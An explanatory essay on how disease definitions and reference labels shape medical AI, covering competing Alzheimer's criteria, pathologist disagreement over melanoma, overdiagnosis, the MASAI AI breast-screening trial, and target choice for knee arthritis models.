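*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), from an Alzheimer's Association workgroup, allows a diagnosis based on one abnormal result from an approved type of test. The test can be an amyloid scan, a spinal-fluid test of certain protein ratios, or a blood test that is about as accurate as the spinal-fluid tests. The leading blood test measures p-tau217, a fragment of tau whose level rises at about the time amyloid becomes visible on a scan.

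Jack and colleagues compare Alzheimer's with a slow-growing cancer, which exists before the patient notices anything. They separate disease from illness, much as Boorse did, and treat symptoms as a result of the disease. They write that people with positive biomarkers and normal memory "are not at risk for a disease they already have."

An amyloid test does not detect tangles, so the workgroup used autopsies to justify diagnosing a disease of plaques and tangles from amyloid alone. Among 4,637 people who had symptoms and at least moderate plaques, 95% also had tangles advanced enough for a pathologist to diagnose Alzheimer's. Among people with similar plaques but no symptoms, the share was 87% of 123 people in one autopsy collection and 74% of 252 in another.

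The workgroup argues that the rest would very likely have developed the full pathology had they lived longer. It cites 34 people who had a positive scan while their memories were normal, later became impaired, and had an autopsy. Of these, 32 had the full pathology. But everyone in this sample had declined, so it is weak evidence about people with a positive scan who stay well.

Many people with Alzheimer's pathology die without developing symptoms. Jack and colleagues reply that death rates rise steeply with age, so something else often kills people before Alzheimer's causes symptoms. They point to Down syndrome, in which the body makes too much amyloid from birth. Nearly everyone with the syndrome has Alzheimer's pathology by their mid-40s, and one study estimated their lifetime risk of dementia at 95%. Their symptoms begin on average in the mid-50s, when fewer people die of other causes.

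### The case for requiring symptoms

The International Working Group answered in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024). It diagnoses the disease only in people who have both a recognised pattern of impairment and positive biomarkers. It accepts the cancer analogy for people with Down syndrome or rare inherited mutations, but not for those with the ordinary form of the disease.

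Dubois and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate that a 65-year-old man with a positive amyloid test has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia. That is 1.7 times the risk of a man of similar age with a negative test, or about 13%. Under the Alzheimer's Association definition, nearly four in five men with a positive test would have a disease that never gave them dementia. In research cohorts, 17% of people whose only abnormality was amyloid progressed to mild cognitive impairment within six years. Dubois and colleagues prefer to compare amyloid with high cholesterol, which doctors treat to prevent a heart attack without diagnosing one.

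They also worry that, as tests for other proteins become available, the biological approach could lead doctors to diagnose a healthy 80-year-old with two or three brain diseases at once. Older brains commonly contain several abnormal proteins as well as damaged blood vessels.

The group makes an exception for people who are almost certain to develop symptoms, whom it calls "presymptomatic" rather than at risk. This covers carriers of certain mutations, people with Down syndrome, and people whose scans show amyloid together with tau that has spread through the outer layer of the brain. Villain (2025), in *Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD*, puts the risk of progression at 5–31% for amyloid alone and describes it as near-deterministic for the combination. So the group will say that someone without symptoms has the disease if their risk is high enough.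 This is easier to defend than always requiring symptoms, but it needs a cut-off for risk, and the group gives no number.

Both sides could accept all of these figures. Lifetime risk depends on how fast the brain changes advance and how soon the person dies of something else. Jack and colleagues think only the first bears on whether the person has a disease. Dubois and colleagues care about what will happen to the patient. *Preclinical Disease or Risk Factor?* connects the biological definition with Boorse's theory and the symptom-based one with Nordenfelt's, in which disease matters because of its effect on a person's life. Wakefield, who requires harm as well as dysfunction, would probably side with the International Working Group until symptoms appeared.

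### What the label does to someone without symptoms

The two groups agree that doctors should not currently test people without symptoms outside research. The Alzheimer's Association workgroup separates what doctors can diagnose from what they should diagnose, and says its advice would change if a drug were shown to prevent decline. Sperling (2026), defending the workgroup's position in *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, concedes that some people with abnormal biomarkers will never become impaired. She argues that researchers still need to recognise a preclinical stage, because treatment may work best before the brain has lost many cells.

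Dubois and colleagues doubt that people will follow the advice against testing. Companies already sell blood tests directly to the public, and under the Alzheimer's Association criteria a buyer without symptoms who tests positive has Alzheimer's disease. The buyer may then want drugs that nobody has shown to help such people. Terman (2026), in *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease*, also notes possible effects on a person's wellbeing, job and insurance.

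Research on telling healthy people their amyloid results is reassuring. But Dubois and colleagues note that careful disclosure includes explaining that a positive result does not mean Alzheimer's disease. Studies of people who heard that explanation can't show that it would be safe to tell healthy people with positive results that they have the disease.

The "at risk" label also has drawbacks. Terman points out that waiting for impairment before diagnosing the disease may delay treatment and make it harder to recruit for prevention trials, and that the International Working Group offers no standard guidance on explaining the risk to patients. The group replies that people who know they are at risk may change their habits, and that it supports prevention research anyway.

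The answer depends heavily on whether early treatment works. In the A4 trial, the drug solanezumab did not slow cognitive decline in people who had amyloid but no cognitive impairment. Another drug could still work, and as of June 2026 a trial of lecanemab in similar people had not reported its main results. Until some treatment helps people at this stage, a diagnosis offers them little more than being told they are at risk, and the International Working Group has the stronger case for clinical care. For drug trial enrolment, the same people qualify under either label.

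However, the choice of definition affects how a trial is judged. Dubois and colleagues write that a purely biological definition would let researchers count a fall in amyloid as success. They cite gantenerumab, which cleared about as much amyloid as an approved drug but did not help patients.

### Counting cases in Norway

Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Alzheimer's disease pathology in the community*, measured p-tau217 in 11,486 blood samples from a health survey in central Norway. Of these, 8,949 came from people aged 70 or over, whom specialists had classed as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or demented. The researchers counted a sample as positive if it contained at least 0.63 picograms of p-tau217 per millilitre.

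Among people aged 70 or over, 10% were cognitively normal with a positive test, which the study calls preclinical disease. A further 10.4% had mild impairment and a positive test (prodromal disease), and 9.8% had dementia and a positive test. Prevalence is therefore about 30% if a positive test is enough for a diagnosis, and about 20% if symptoms are also required.

| Who counts as having the disease | Calculation | Prevalence at 70 or over |
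|---|---|---|
| People with dementia and a positive test | 9.8 | 9.8% |
| International Working Group: any impairment and a positive test | 10.4 + 9.8 | 20.2% |
| Alzheimer's Association: anyone with a positive test | 10 + 10.4 + 9.8 | 30.2% |

Out of every 1,000 people, 100 have Alzheimer's disease under one 2024 definition but are only at risk under the other, from the International Working Group. The middle row is approximate because the group requires particular patterns of impairment and a scan or spinal-fluid test, and was still waiting for blood tests to be approved. A few of the people without symptoms might also count as presymptomatic, but finding them would take tau scans.

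The study's overall figure for positive tests in this age group is 33.4%, higher than the 30.2% in the table, probably because the denominators differ. If 60% of people with dementia tested positive, and those who did made up 9.8% of the total, then people with dementia were about 16% of the total. The same calculation for the other two groups brings all three to only 91%. The stage figures therefore seem to be shares of all participants, including the tenth who gave no blood. Among people with a result, the two definitions would give about 33% and 22%.

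Between 13.5% and 27.6% of people, depending on age, had a blood marker level between the clearly negative and clearly positive cut-offs. The prevalence figures do not count them as positive, though Aarsland and colleagues think many of them have the brain changes. Other people test positive without having the changes. Using accuracy figures from earlier studies, the team estimated that 77% of positive results were correct overall, but only 60% at ages 70 to 74. With more cautious assumptions, the figures were 72% and 53%. These estimates are partly circular, because they use prevalence figures from the same blood test.

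The marker was also higher in people with poor kidney function, although earlier research suggests that this hardly affects the test's accuracy. Only 51% of those invited took part, and a quarter of participants with dementia gave no blood. The researchers adjusted for both. The population was mostly white, and Terman cites false-positive rates for blood tests of up to 42% in non-white groups, a figure he treats as an upper bound.

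Age also complicates the match between the biological definition and Boorse's theory. Among Norwegians over 90, 65% tested positive for Alzheimer's changes. Boorse's theory compares people with others in their age group, so it might treat these changes as normal at 90, while the Alzheimer's Association criteria treat them as a disease at any age.

### How research datasets label people

Most dementia models are trained on data from volunteers in long-running research projects. The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools records from more than 40 American research centres. Participants return each year for memory and thinking tests, and clinicians record whether each person is normal, mildly impaired or demented, and the suspected cause of any impairment. Some participants also have scans, and some are autopsied.

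The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), another American project, sorted its first volunteers into three groups in a similar way. It used the Mini-Mental State Examination (a short test of memory and orientation), the Clinical Dementia Rating (which grades how well someone copes in daily life) and a separate memory test. Volunteers in the Alzheimer's group also had to meet the 1984 criteria for probable Alzheimer's disease. ADNI did not require an amyloid test for any of the groups. A model trained on these labels therefore learns something close to the 1984 definition, regardless of what its developers call the output.

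These clinical labels often differ from what pathologists find. *From clinical judgment to biology* (Medina-Rioja, Llorente-Vidrio and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of clinical diagnosis at about 70% when checked against autopsy, even in specialist centres. In Norway, 19% of people with dementia had a blood marker level low enough to make Alzheimer's changes unlikely.

*Neuro-Duo-MIL* (Islam, Sumayya and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on ADNI's labels that combines brain scans with 12 other inputs. The model put 120 of 127 test subjects in the right group (94.5%). But its inputs include the Mini-Mental State score and the Clinical Dementia Rating, which ADNI used in assigning subjects to those groups. A diabetes model given the patient's HbA1c has the same problem. The researchers compared different ways of reading the scans but did not report how the model performs without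 the clinical scores.

### Scoring against the clinic or against the brain

The Norwegian figures show how the same model outputs, for the same people, score differently under the two standards. Suppose a model labels everyone over 70 who has dementia, and nobody else, as having Alzheimer's disease. Its output matches clinicians' dementia labels perfectly. But 302 of every 1,000 people in this age group have the blood marker, and the model flags only 98 of them, a sensitivity of 32%. Of the people it flags, 60% have the marker. If it also flags everyone with mild impairment, it finds 202 of the 302, or 67%, but its precision falls to 42%.

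Published studies rarely hold so much constant. Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026) trained models on 950 NACC participants who had both a brain scan and an autopsy, in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*. They also list earlier results, including two from ADNI. Gupta and colleagues (2019) scored a model against clinical groups, and Lew and colleagues (2023) scored one against amyloid scans. Balanced accuracy, in the last row, is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5.

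| Study | Data | Scored against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | ADNI | Clinical group (three groups) | Accuracy 94.5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | ADNI | Clinical group (Alzheimer's or healthy) | AUROC 0.98 |
| Lew and colleagues | ADNI | Amyloid scan | AUROC 0.79 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | NACC | Amyloid at autopsy | Balanced accuracy 0.72, from scans alone |

Models score lower against amyloid in this table, but this is not a controlled comparison because the studies used different people, inputs and measures. Gupta and colleagues left mildly impaired people out of the comparison in the table, which made the task easier, and gave their model spinal-fluid proteins. Lew and colleagues used scans with clinical and genetic data. Ordinary brain scans show shrinkage and are poor at detecting early amyloid, so some of the difference would remain even if every label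 were correct. Some studies also have inflated scores because they put images from the same person in both the training and test sets. Islam and colleagues avoided this and warn against comparing accuracy across studies.

In the autopsy study, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' model had a balanced accuracy for amyloid of 0.72 from scans alone. When they added information such as age, genes and clinical diagnosis, it rose to between 0.74 and 0.85, depending on how many other conditions the model had to predict. But one of the added inputs was the time between the scan and the person's death, which a doctor can't know for a living patient, so the 0.72 is a better guide to clinical use.

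*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing one model against both standards. The team trained a model on clinicians' diagnoses, using nine datasets with 51,269 participants. According to a summary by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.94 for separating normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, 0.96 for identifying the cause of dementia, and 0.78 on average when two causes occurred together. The model's predictions also agreed with biomarker and autopsy findings.

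That agreement is encouraging, but a model that only copied clinicians would show some of it too, because clinicians are right more often than not. Testing the model on people whose clinical and biological labels differ would show whether it does more than copy clinicians. Kolachalama (2025), who leads the same laboratory, describes later work in *Multimodal AI for Biomarker and Etiological Assessment of Dementias* that estimates the results of amyloid and tau scans directly. Such a model no longer has to rely on a clinician's opinion, but it takes the biomarker as its target.

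*Dynamic Classification of Latent Disease Progression with Auxiliary Surrogate Labels* (Cai, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of label. It treats the true disease as a hidden state that changes over time, each clinical diagnosis as an error-prone report of that state, and the autopsy as the true state at the last visit. Once trained, the model predicts from test results without a diagnosis. It was better than the alternatives at telling Alzheimer's from Lewy body dementia, which has similar early symptoms.

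The method suits that task because a patient with dementia needs to know its cause. It also relies on the biological definition. If someone died with plaques and tangles after a lifetime of normal memory tests, the method would count the final "normal" diagnoses as mistakes, while the International Working Group would consider them correct.

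## Early melanoma and breast cancer

Cancer datasets usually take their labels from pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. Pathologists often disagree about early cancers, and some lesions that plainly meet the diagnostic criteria would never have made the patient ill. These problems exist even though pathologists can see the abnormal cells, which makes their diagnoses look more secure than a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a blood test.

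### Eight pathologists and 792 skin lesions

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. A mole is a harmless growth of the same cells, and an early melanoma can look very similar to one. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) studied 792 suspected melanomas that doctors had removed at eight German university hospitals. Eight pathologists from outside those hospitals, with a median of 34 years' experience, each read all the slides alone, with details such as the patient's age and where on the body the lesion was.

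The pathologists classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, which has grown into the deeper skin; non-invasive melanoma, whose cells are still in the top layer; a mole; or something else. All eight agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and five to seven agreed on another 296. The most experienced panel member decided the remaining 72, which had no majority.

| Final label | Lesions | All eight agreed | No majority | Kappa |
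|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | 199 | 97 (49%) | 37 | 0.725 |
| Non-invasive melanoma | 73 | 10 (14%) | 6 | 0.428 |
| Mole | 373 | 238 (64%) | 18 | 0.742 |
| Something else | 147 | 79 (54%) | 11 | 0.807 |
| All lesions | 792 | 424 (54%) | 72 | 0.701 |

This version of kappa is for more than two raters. For each diagnosis, it measures how well the raters agree on whether a lesion belongs in that category or another. Agreement was high for three of the diagnoses and barely moderate for non-invasive melanoma.

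The panel had nearly as much difficulty agreeing on thin invasive melanomas. Of the 103 that were no more than 1 mm thick, it was unanimous on 23 and had no majority on 34. Of the 96 thicker ones, it was unanimous on 74 and had no majority on 3. Most melanomas found by screening are thin, so the labels are less reliable for the cases that a screening model most needs to learn.

Individual pathologists called between 18.8% and 28.9% of the lesions invasive melanoma, and between 4.7% and 18.6% non-invasive. The pathologist who broke the ties in the 72 split cases had the panel's highest share of invasive diagnoses and its lowest share of non-invasive ones, and labelled 37 of the 72 as invasive. One person's judgment therefore determined the labels for about a fifth of the invasive melanomas in the dataset and a third of the thin ones.

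The panel also disagreed with the hospitals' diagnoses on 118 lesions (14.9%). It reclassified 53 that the hospitals had called invasive melanoma, 27 of them as non-invasive, 15 as moles and 11 as something else. It also found 15 melanomas among lesions the hospitals had called moles. For 11 of the 118, all eight panel members independently disagreed with the hospital and gave the same diagnosis as each other, which suggests an ordinary mistake at the hospital.

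At one hospital the panel disagreed with only 5.7% of diagnoses, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other five with enough cases to compare. That hospital requires two pathologists to confirm every melanoma and routinely uses extra stains on doubtful lesions. The panel may have been wrong in some of the disagreements elsewhere, because its members saw only the standard stain. Haggenmüller and colleagues recommend that at least two pathologists read each case. This would catch slips, but both pathologists could still agree on a diagnosis that earlier pathologists would have rejected.

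### Old moles, new melanomas

Pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read lesions diagnosed 20 years earlier, without knowing the original diagnoses. They classed about a third of the lesions once called atypical moles as melanoma, according to Elder (2024), in *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*. That is a large share, and Elder, a pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania, takes it as evidence that pathologists now define melanoma more broadly. Part of the change could be ordinary disagreement, since pathologists often disagree about atypical moles, and re-reading old melanomas might reclassify some as moles.

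He reports a similar pattern among pathologists working at the same time. Specialists in skin pathology are more likely than general surgical pathologists to call a borderline lesion a thin melanoma rather than a mole. Pathologists asked to distinguish severely atypical moles from the earliest invasive melanomas agreed only 50% of the time.

A hospital archive covering those two decades would therefore contain similar lesions with opposite labels. A model trained on the older slides would classify some lesions as moles that a pathologist today would call melanoma, and a test against today's labels would count these as misses. Whether these misses matter to the patient depends on how the lesions would have developed.

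### What overdiagnosis means

Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a condition that meets the criteria for a disease but would never have caused the person symptoms or death. It is easy to confuse with other errors. Suppose a breast screening clinic calls back three women, Anna, Beth and Carol, because of something on their mammograms:

- Anna's biopsy shows no cancer. Her mammogram result was a false positive, because the test said yes and the reference standard said no.
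- Beth's pathologist reports cancer, but has misread the slide, and a more careful reading under the same criteria would find a harmless lump. Beth has a misdiagnosis, and a second pathologist could correct it.
- Carol's cells meet every criterion for cancer, and any competent pathologist would say so. But her cancer would have grown so slowly that she would have died of a stroke at 90 without ever knowing about it. Carol has been overdiagnosed, although nobody misread anything.

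The terms are often confused in practice. Haggenmüller and colleagues use "overdiagnosis" for biopsies of suspected melanomas that turned out to be something else, and for melanomas that the panel downgraded. Under the definition above, the biopsies followed false positives and the downgraded melanomas were misdiagnoses.

Carol loses the most from her diagnosis. She may have surgery she does not need, and Elder notes that people treated for even the earliest melanomas often live with a strong fear that the cancer will return and can have trouble getting insurance. Wakefield would not count her lesion as a disorder, because it would never have harmed her. But this is little help to someone labelling a dataset, who can't tell Carol's slide from that of a woman whose cancer would have killed her.

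### Counting cases that nobody can identify

Once a surgeon has removed Carol's cancer, nobody can observe what it would have done. Even if she had refused treatment, her doctors could have confirmed overdiagnosis only after she died of something else. Researchers therefore estimate how many people in a group were overdiagnosed, without knowing which ones.

The most direct method is a randomised trial with long follow-up. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 200,000 women to two equal groups, offer one group screening for ten years, and then follow both groups for ten more years without screening.

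| | Screened group | Unscreened group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the first ten years | 600 | 450 |
| Cancers in the next ten years | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 1,100 | 1,050 |

Screening finds 150 extra cancers in the first ten years. In the next ten, the screened group has 100 fewer cancers than the unscreened group, which suggests that screening had found 100 of the extra cancers early. The other 50 never appear in the unscreened group, so they are the estimate of overdiagnosis. Researchers can accurately report this as 8% of the cancers diagnosed during the screening years or 5% of all the cancers expected without screening. Because the estimate is a difference between two totals, nobody can tell which 50 women were overdiagnosed.

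Long trials are rare, so researchers also compare trends in diagnoses and deaths. In the United States, melanoma diagnoses have risen steeply over the last 50 years, while the death rate changed little until about 2013, when it began to fall as better drugs arrived. Elder concludes that many of the extra diagnoses were of lesions that would never have killed anyone. But Haggenmüller and colleagues attribute the worldwide rise in melanoma largely to ultraviolet light, and if dangerous melanomas did become more common, earlier removal could have kept deaths level. Elder argues that doctors would then have had to catch nearly all the dangerous ones, because any they missed would have raised the death rate. Overdiagnosis is therefore likely to be common, but these trends do not give a reliable figure for how common.

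Elder also cites survival figures, which are weaker evidence. In one study, all 161 patients whose melanomas had not started to form a growing mass in the deeper skin were alive ten years later. In another, none of almost 1,000 people under 44 with a certain type of thin melanoma died of it within seven years. He calls the second result direct evidence of overdiagnosis. But these patients had their lesions removed, so surgery may have cured melanomas that would otherwise have killed them.

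### Adamson and Welch's argument

In December 2019 the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the screening researcher Gilbert Welch argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that AI could make overdiagnosis worse. They gave a fuller account for general readers in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. Their argument has six steps:

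1. Developers train cancer-detection models on images labelled "cancer" or "not cancer".
2. Those labels come from pathologists who examined biopsies.
3. Pathologists see how the tissue looks at one moment, while patients need to know whether the lesion will cause symptoms or shorten their lives. Some lesions that meet the pathological definition of cancer never will, and pathologists disagree most about small, early ones.
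4. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to find what pathologists call cancer, whether or not it would do harm.
5. AI reads images quickly and cheaply, so doctors will be tempted to order more tests. It will also pick out subtler abnormalities, which will lead to more biopsies.
6. Pathologists will then have to judge more borderline tissue, and more people will receive a diagnosis of a cancer that would never have harmed them.

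The German panel's results support at least the third step's claim about disagreement. The fourth step follows from how training works. But these steps show only that a model would reproduce existing overdiagnosis, since a model that read the same biopsies as a pathologist and used the same diagnostic threshold would diagnose the same patients. The predicted increase depends on the fifth step, which concerns how many tests doctors will order and how many lesions AI will find in them.

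A model that reads mammograms affects how many women have a biopsy, but a pathologist still makes the diagnosis. If a model read the biopsy slides instead, it would make the diagnosis itself, using one fixed version of a definition that has already changed within a single career.

One response to the argument is to improve the labels by having panels check diagnoses, as Haggenmüller and colleagues suggest. This would reduce cases like Beth's but would not help Carol, whose label is correct. Training a model to predict harm directly is also difficult, because surgeons remove nearly every lesion that a pathologist calls melanoma, leaving little data on how those lesions would have developed untreated. Elder makes a related complaint about the molecular tests sold to help with doubtful moles. Researchers have mostly checked them against expert opinion and rarely against deaths.

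### A third label for doubtful cases

Adamson and Welch did not expect AI to settle what counts as cancer. "Machine learning cannot solve the gold-standard problem, but it could further expose it," they wrote, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint*. They proposed that a diverse panel of pathologists read every biopsy used in training and that developers label each one as unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, or disputed. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* reports their suggestion that doctors look again at the disputed lesions and perhaps treat them more conservatively.

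This third label would answer Gitau's objection to majority votes. A patient whose panel was divided would learn something true and useful, and might choose to have the lesion monitored instead of more surgery.

But the doubtful group could be large. In the German study, the panel was not unanimous on 368 of 792 lesions. Fewer would count as doubtful under Adamson and Welch's scheme, because some splits were between two types of melanoma or two harmless conditions. Among thin invasive melanomas, though, the panel was not unanimous on 80 of 103.

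The size of the group also depends on the size of the panel. Suppose each pathologist has a 90% chance of calling a certain lesion cancer, independently of the others. Two pathologists would agree about it 82% of the time, but all eight members of a larger panel would agree only 43% of the time. A developer who hired more readers would therefore label more lesions as doubtful, even for the same set of lesions.

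The more serious objection is that disagreement measures doubt about the diagnosis, while overdiagnosis depends on what the lesion would have done. Eight pathologists who share a broad definition can all call a lesion melanoma when it would never have spread, and they can also split over a dangerous melanoma that looks like a mole. Adamson and Welch argued that patients should be more optimistic if their panel disagreed. This is plausible, since small lesions cause the most disagreement and tend to be less dangerous, but testing it would require following patients whose panels had disagreed.

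Elder would define the middle category by features of the lesion instead of by votes. He suggests the provisional name "melanocytic neoplasm of low malignant potential" for growths that meet a list of conditions, including a thickness of no more than 0.8 mm, no dividing cells, no ulceration and no mass growing in the deeper skin. Deaths among patients with these growths are extremely rare. This definition is closer to what patients want to know than a vote is, and the size of the category does not depend on how many pathologists a developer can afford. But the definition relies on the survival of people who had surgery, so it cannot show that leaving these lesions alone would be safe.

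### The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

Breast screening gives the best evidence on whether AI finds more cancers in practice. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers in southern Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

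Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, describe how the trial used AI. A commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. Radiologists made every decision, and they called back only 39% of the women in the system's very highest risk group. The trial's reference standard was the pathologist's report, the standard that Adamson and Welch criticise.

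| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screens | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False positives hardly changed. An overdiagnosed woman counts as a true positive, so a programme could overdiagnose more women while its false-positive rate stayed the same.

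In situ cancers, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into the surrounding tissue, are often suspected of being overdiagnosed because many would never become invasive. The trial found 51% more of them with AI, but the numbers were small and the true increase could be anywhere from 3% to 119%. Hernström and colleagues reply that most of the extra cases were not of the mildest type. Nearly all the in situ cancers were in the milk ducts, and pathologists grade these from I to III by how abnormal the cells look. Both groups had 3 grade I cases, but the AI group had 9 more of grade II and 12 more of grade III, the type most likely to become invasive. The researchers accept that the grade II cases could add to overdiagnosis.

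Their discussion of overdiagnosis focuses on in situ cancers, but invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too, particularly slow-growing ones. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers in the AI group, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But the AI group also had more cancers of the aggressive "triple-negative" type, 16 compared with 6 in the other group. The extra cancers probably include some that would have killed and some that would never have mattered, but examining them under a microscope cannot show how many there are of each.

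### Cancers that appeared between screens

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Unlike cancers found at screening, these are usually found because the woman notices a symptom, so few are overdiagnosed. If AI were finding dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

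Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 with AI and 93 without. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, and they did, but they did not show that it was better. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless calls the 12% drop a clinically relevant improvement, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

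The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Including those found at screening, there were 82 large cancers in the AI group and 96 in the other. One would expect fewer large cancers if AI were catching dangerous cancers early, but chance could easily produce a gap of 14.

Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose from 73.8% (262 of 355 cancers) without AI to 80.5% (338 of 420) with it. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers diagnosed, at screening or in the interval, that screening found. It can rise without any woman benefiting. If AI had found the same 262 cancers as standard reading plus 76 harmless ones, and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

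For in situ cancers, the same calculation does not show the increase at all. Subtracting the invasive interval cancers from all interval cancers leaves 7 in situ ones in the AI group and 4 in the other group. Screening found 68 of 75 in situ cancers with AI (91%) and 45 of 49 without it (92%), so sensitivity was about the same even though the AI group had about 50% more in situ cancers. In situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so the ones that screening misses seldom appear in the count.

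### What the trials can show about overdiagnosis

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that most of the extra cancers found in MASAI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, "suggesting a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". The paper is right that a useful screening programme would find such cancers, but so would one that overdiagnosed people, because harmless cancers also tend to be small and to stay out of the lymph nodes.

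Better evidence would come from counting later cancers, as in the invented trial above. After two years of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the interval, which left an excess of 65. Some of those 65 would have turned up in the other group at its next screening or years later. The rest are overdiagnosis, and two years is too short to tell them apart.

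Longer follow-up of the same women may not settle it either. Both groups were having mammograms, so the trial can measure only the overdiagnosis that AI adds to what screening already causes. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI in routine screening. If the women in the standard group now have AI-supported mammograms, AI will find harmless cancers in them too. The cancer totals in the two groups would then converge, just as they would if AI had only found dangerous cancers early.

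*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up records. The system detected a quarter of the interval cancers, which human readers had missed. Most of these women presumably went on to have symptoms, so their cancers were not harmless. This is good evidence that AI can find some cancers that matter, but it cannot show how many more harmless cancers the system would detect, or whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome for the women the system flagged.

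Extra testing, the fifth step in Adamson and Welch's argument, has also begun. In a trial called ScreenTrustMRI, an AI system picked out women whose mammograms were clear but whose risk of breast cancer seemed high, and some of them had an additional MRI scan. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan. A reduction this large may well save lives, but the rate does not measure how many women were treated because of the scan for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

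MASAI, which tested one AI system in one country, is so far the only randomised trial to have shown that AI raises detection, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025. England has now started a much larger trial, EDITH (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will invite nearly 700,000 women, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will run for three years. English women have a mammogram every three years, so the trial will cover about one round of screening. That should be enough to show whether AI finds more cancers in a second country, but researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to estimate how many of those cancers were harmless.

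## Knee arthritis and health need as choices of what to predict

Developers can train a model that reads knee X-rays to predict either the radiologist's verdict or the pain the patient reports, and the two often disagree. Developers of cancer models have to rely on the pathologist, because a patient cannot know whether the tumour her surgeon removed would ever have harmed her. One study kept the same knee patients but changed the target variable from the radiologist's verdict to the patient's report. Another made a similar change, also with the same patients, for an algorithm that chose which Americans got extra medical help.

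### Damaged knees and painful knees

In knee osteoarthritis the cartilage wears away and spurs of bone grow around the joint. Radiologists grade it from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, mainly by the spurs and by how far the gap between the bones has narrowed. Grade 2 is the usual threshold for arthritis. The scale dates from the 1950s, and its developers worked with white British patients.

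Most AI systems for knees learn to reproduce this grade. *Artificial intelligence in diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis and prediction of arthroplasty outcomes* describes one that reached a kappa of 0.83, about the level of agreement between surgeons, although its average accuracy was only 67%. *Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading Using Contrastive Learning Image Pre-Training* is a more recent example.

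The X-ray grade is a poor guide to pain. Some people with badly worn joints feel little pain, and others are in severe pain with almost no visible damage. So specialists can reasonably differ over whether osteoarthritis means any joint damage or only joint damage that hurts. *A Progressive Risk Formulation* says that doctors generally diagnose it from symptoms and X-ray findings together, but researchers often drop the symptoms and count anyone with a grade of 2 or more. Boorse could accept a painless worn joint as a disease if the wear was unusual for the person's age, while Cooper would ask whether it was bad for the person to have. This disagreement resembles the one over Alzheimer's disease, except that here the biological measure may be incomplete.

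### Training a network on pain

In 2021 a team of American researchers used this mismatch to study a racial gap in knee pain. Black patients report more pain than white patients, even when their X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or from damage that the grade misses. The first explanation supports offering psychological and social help, and the second supports treating the joint.

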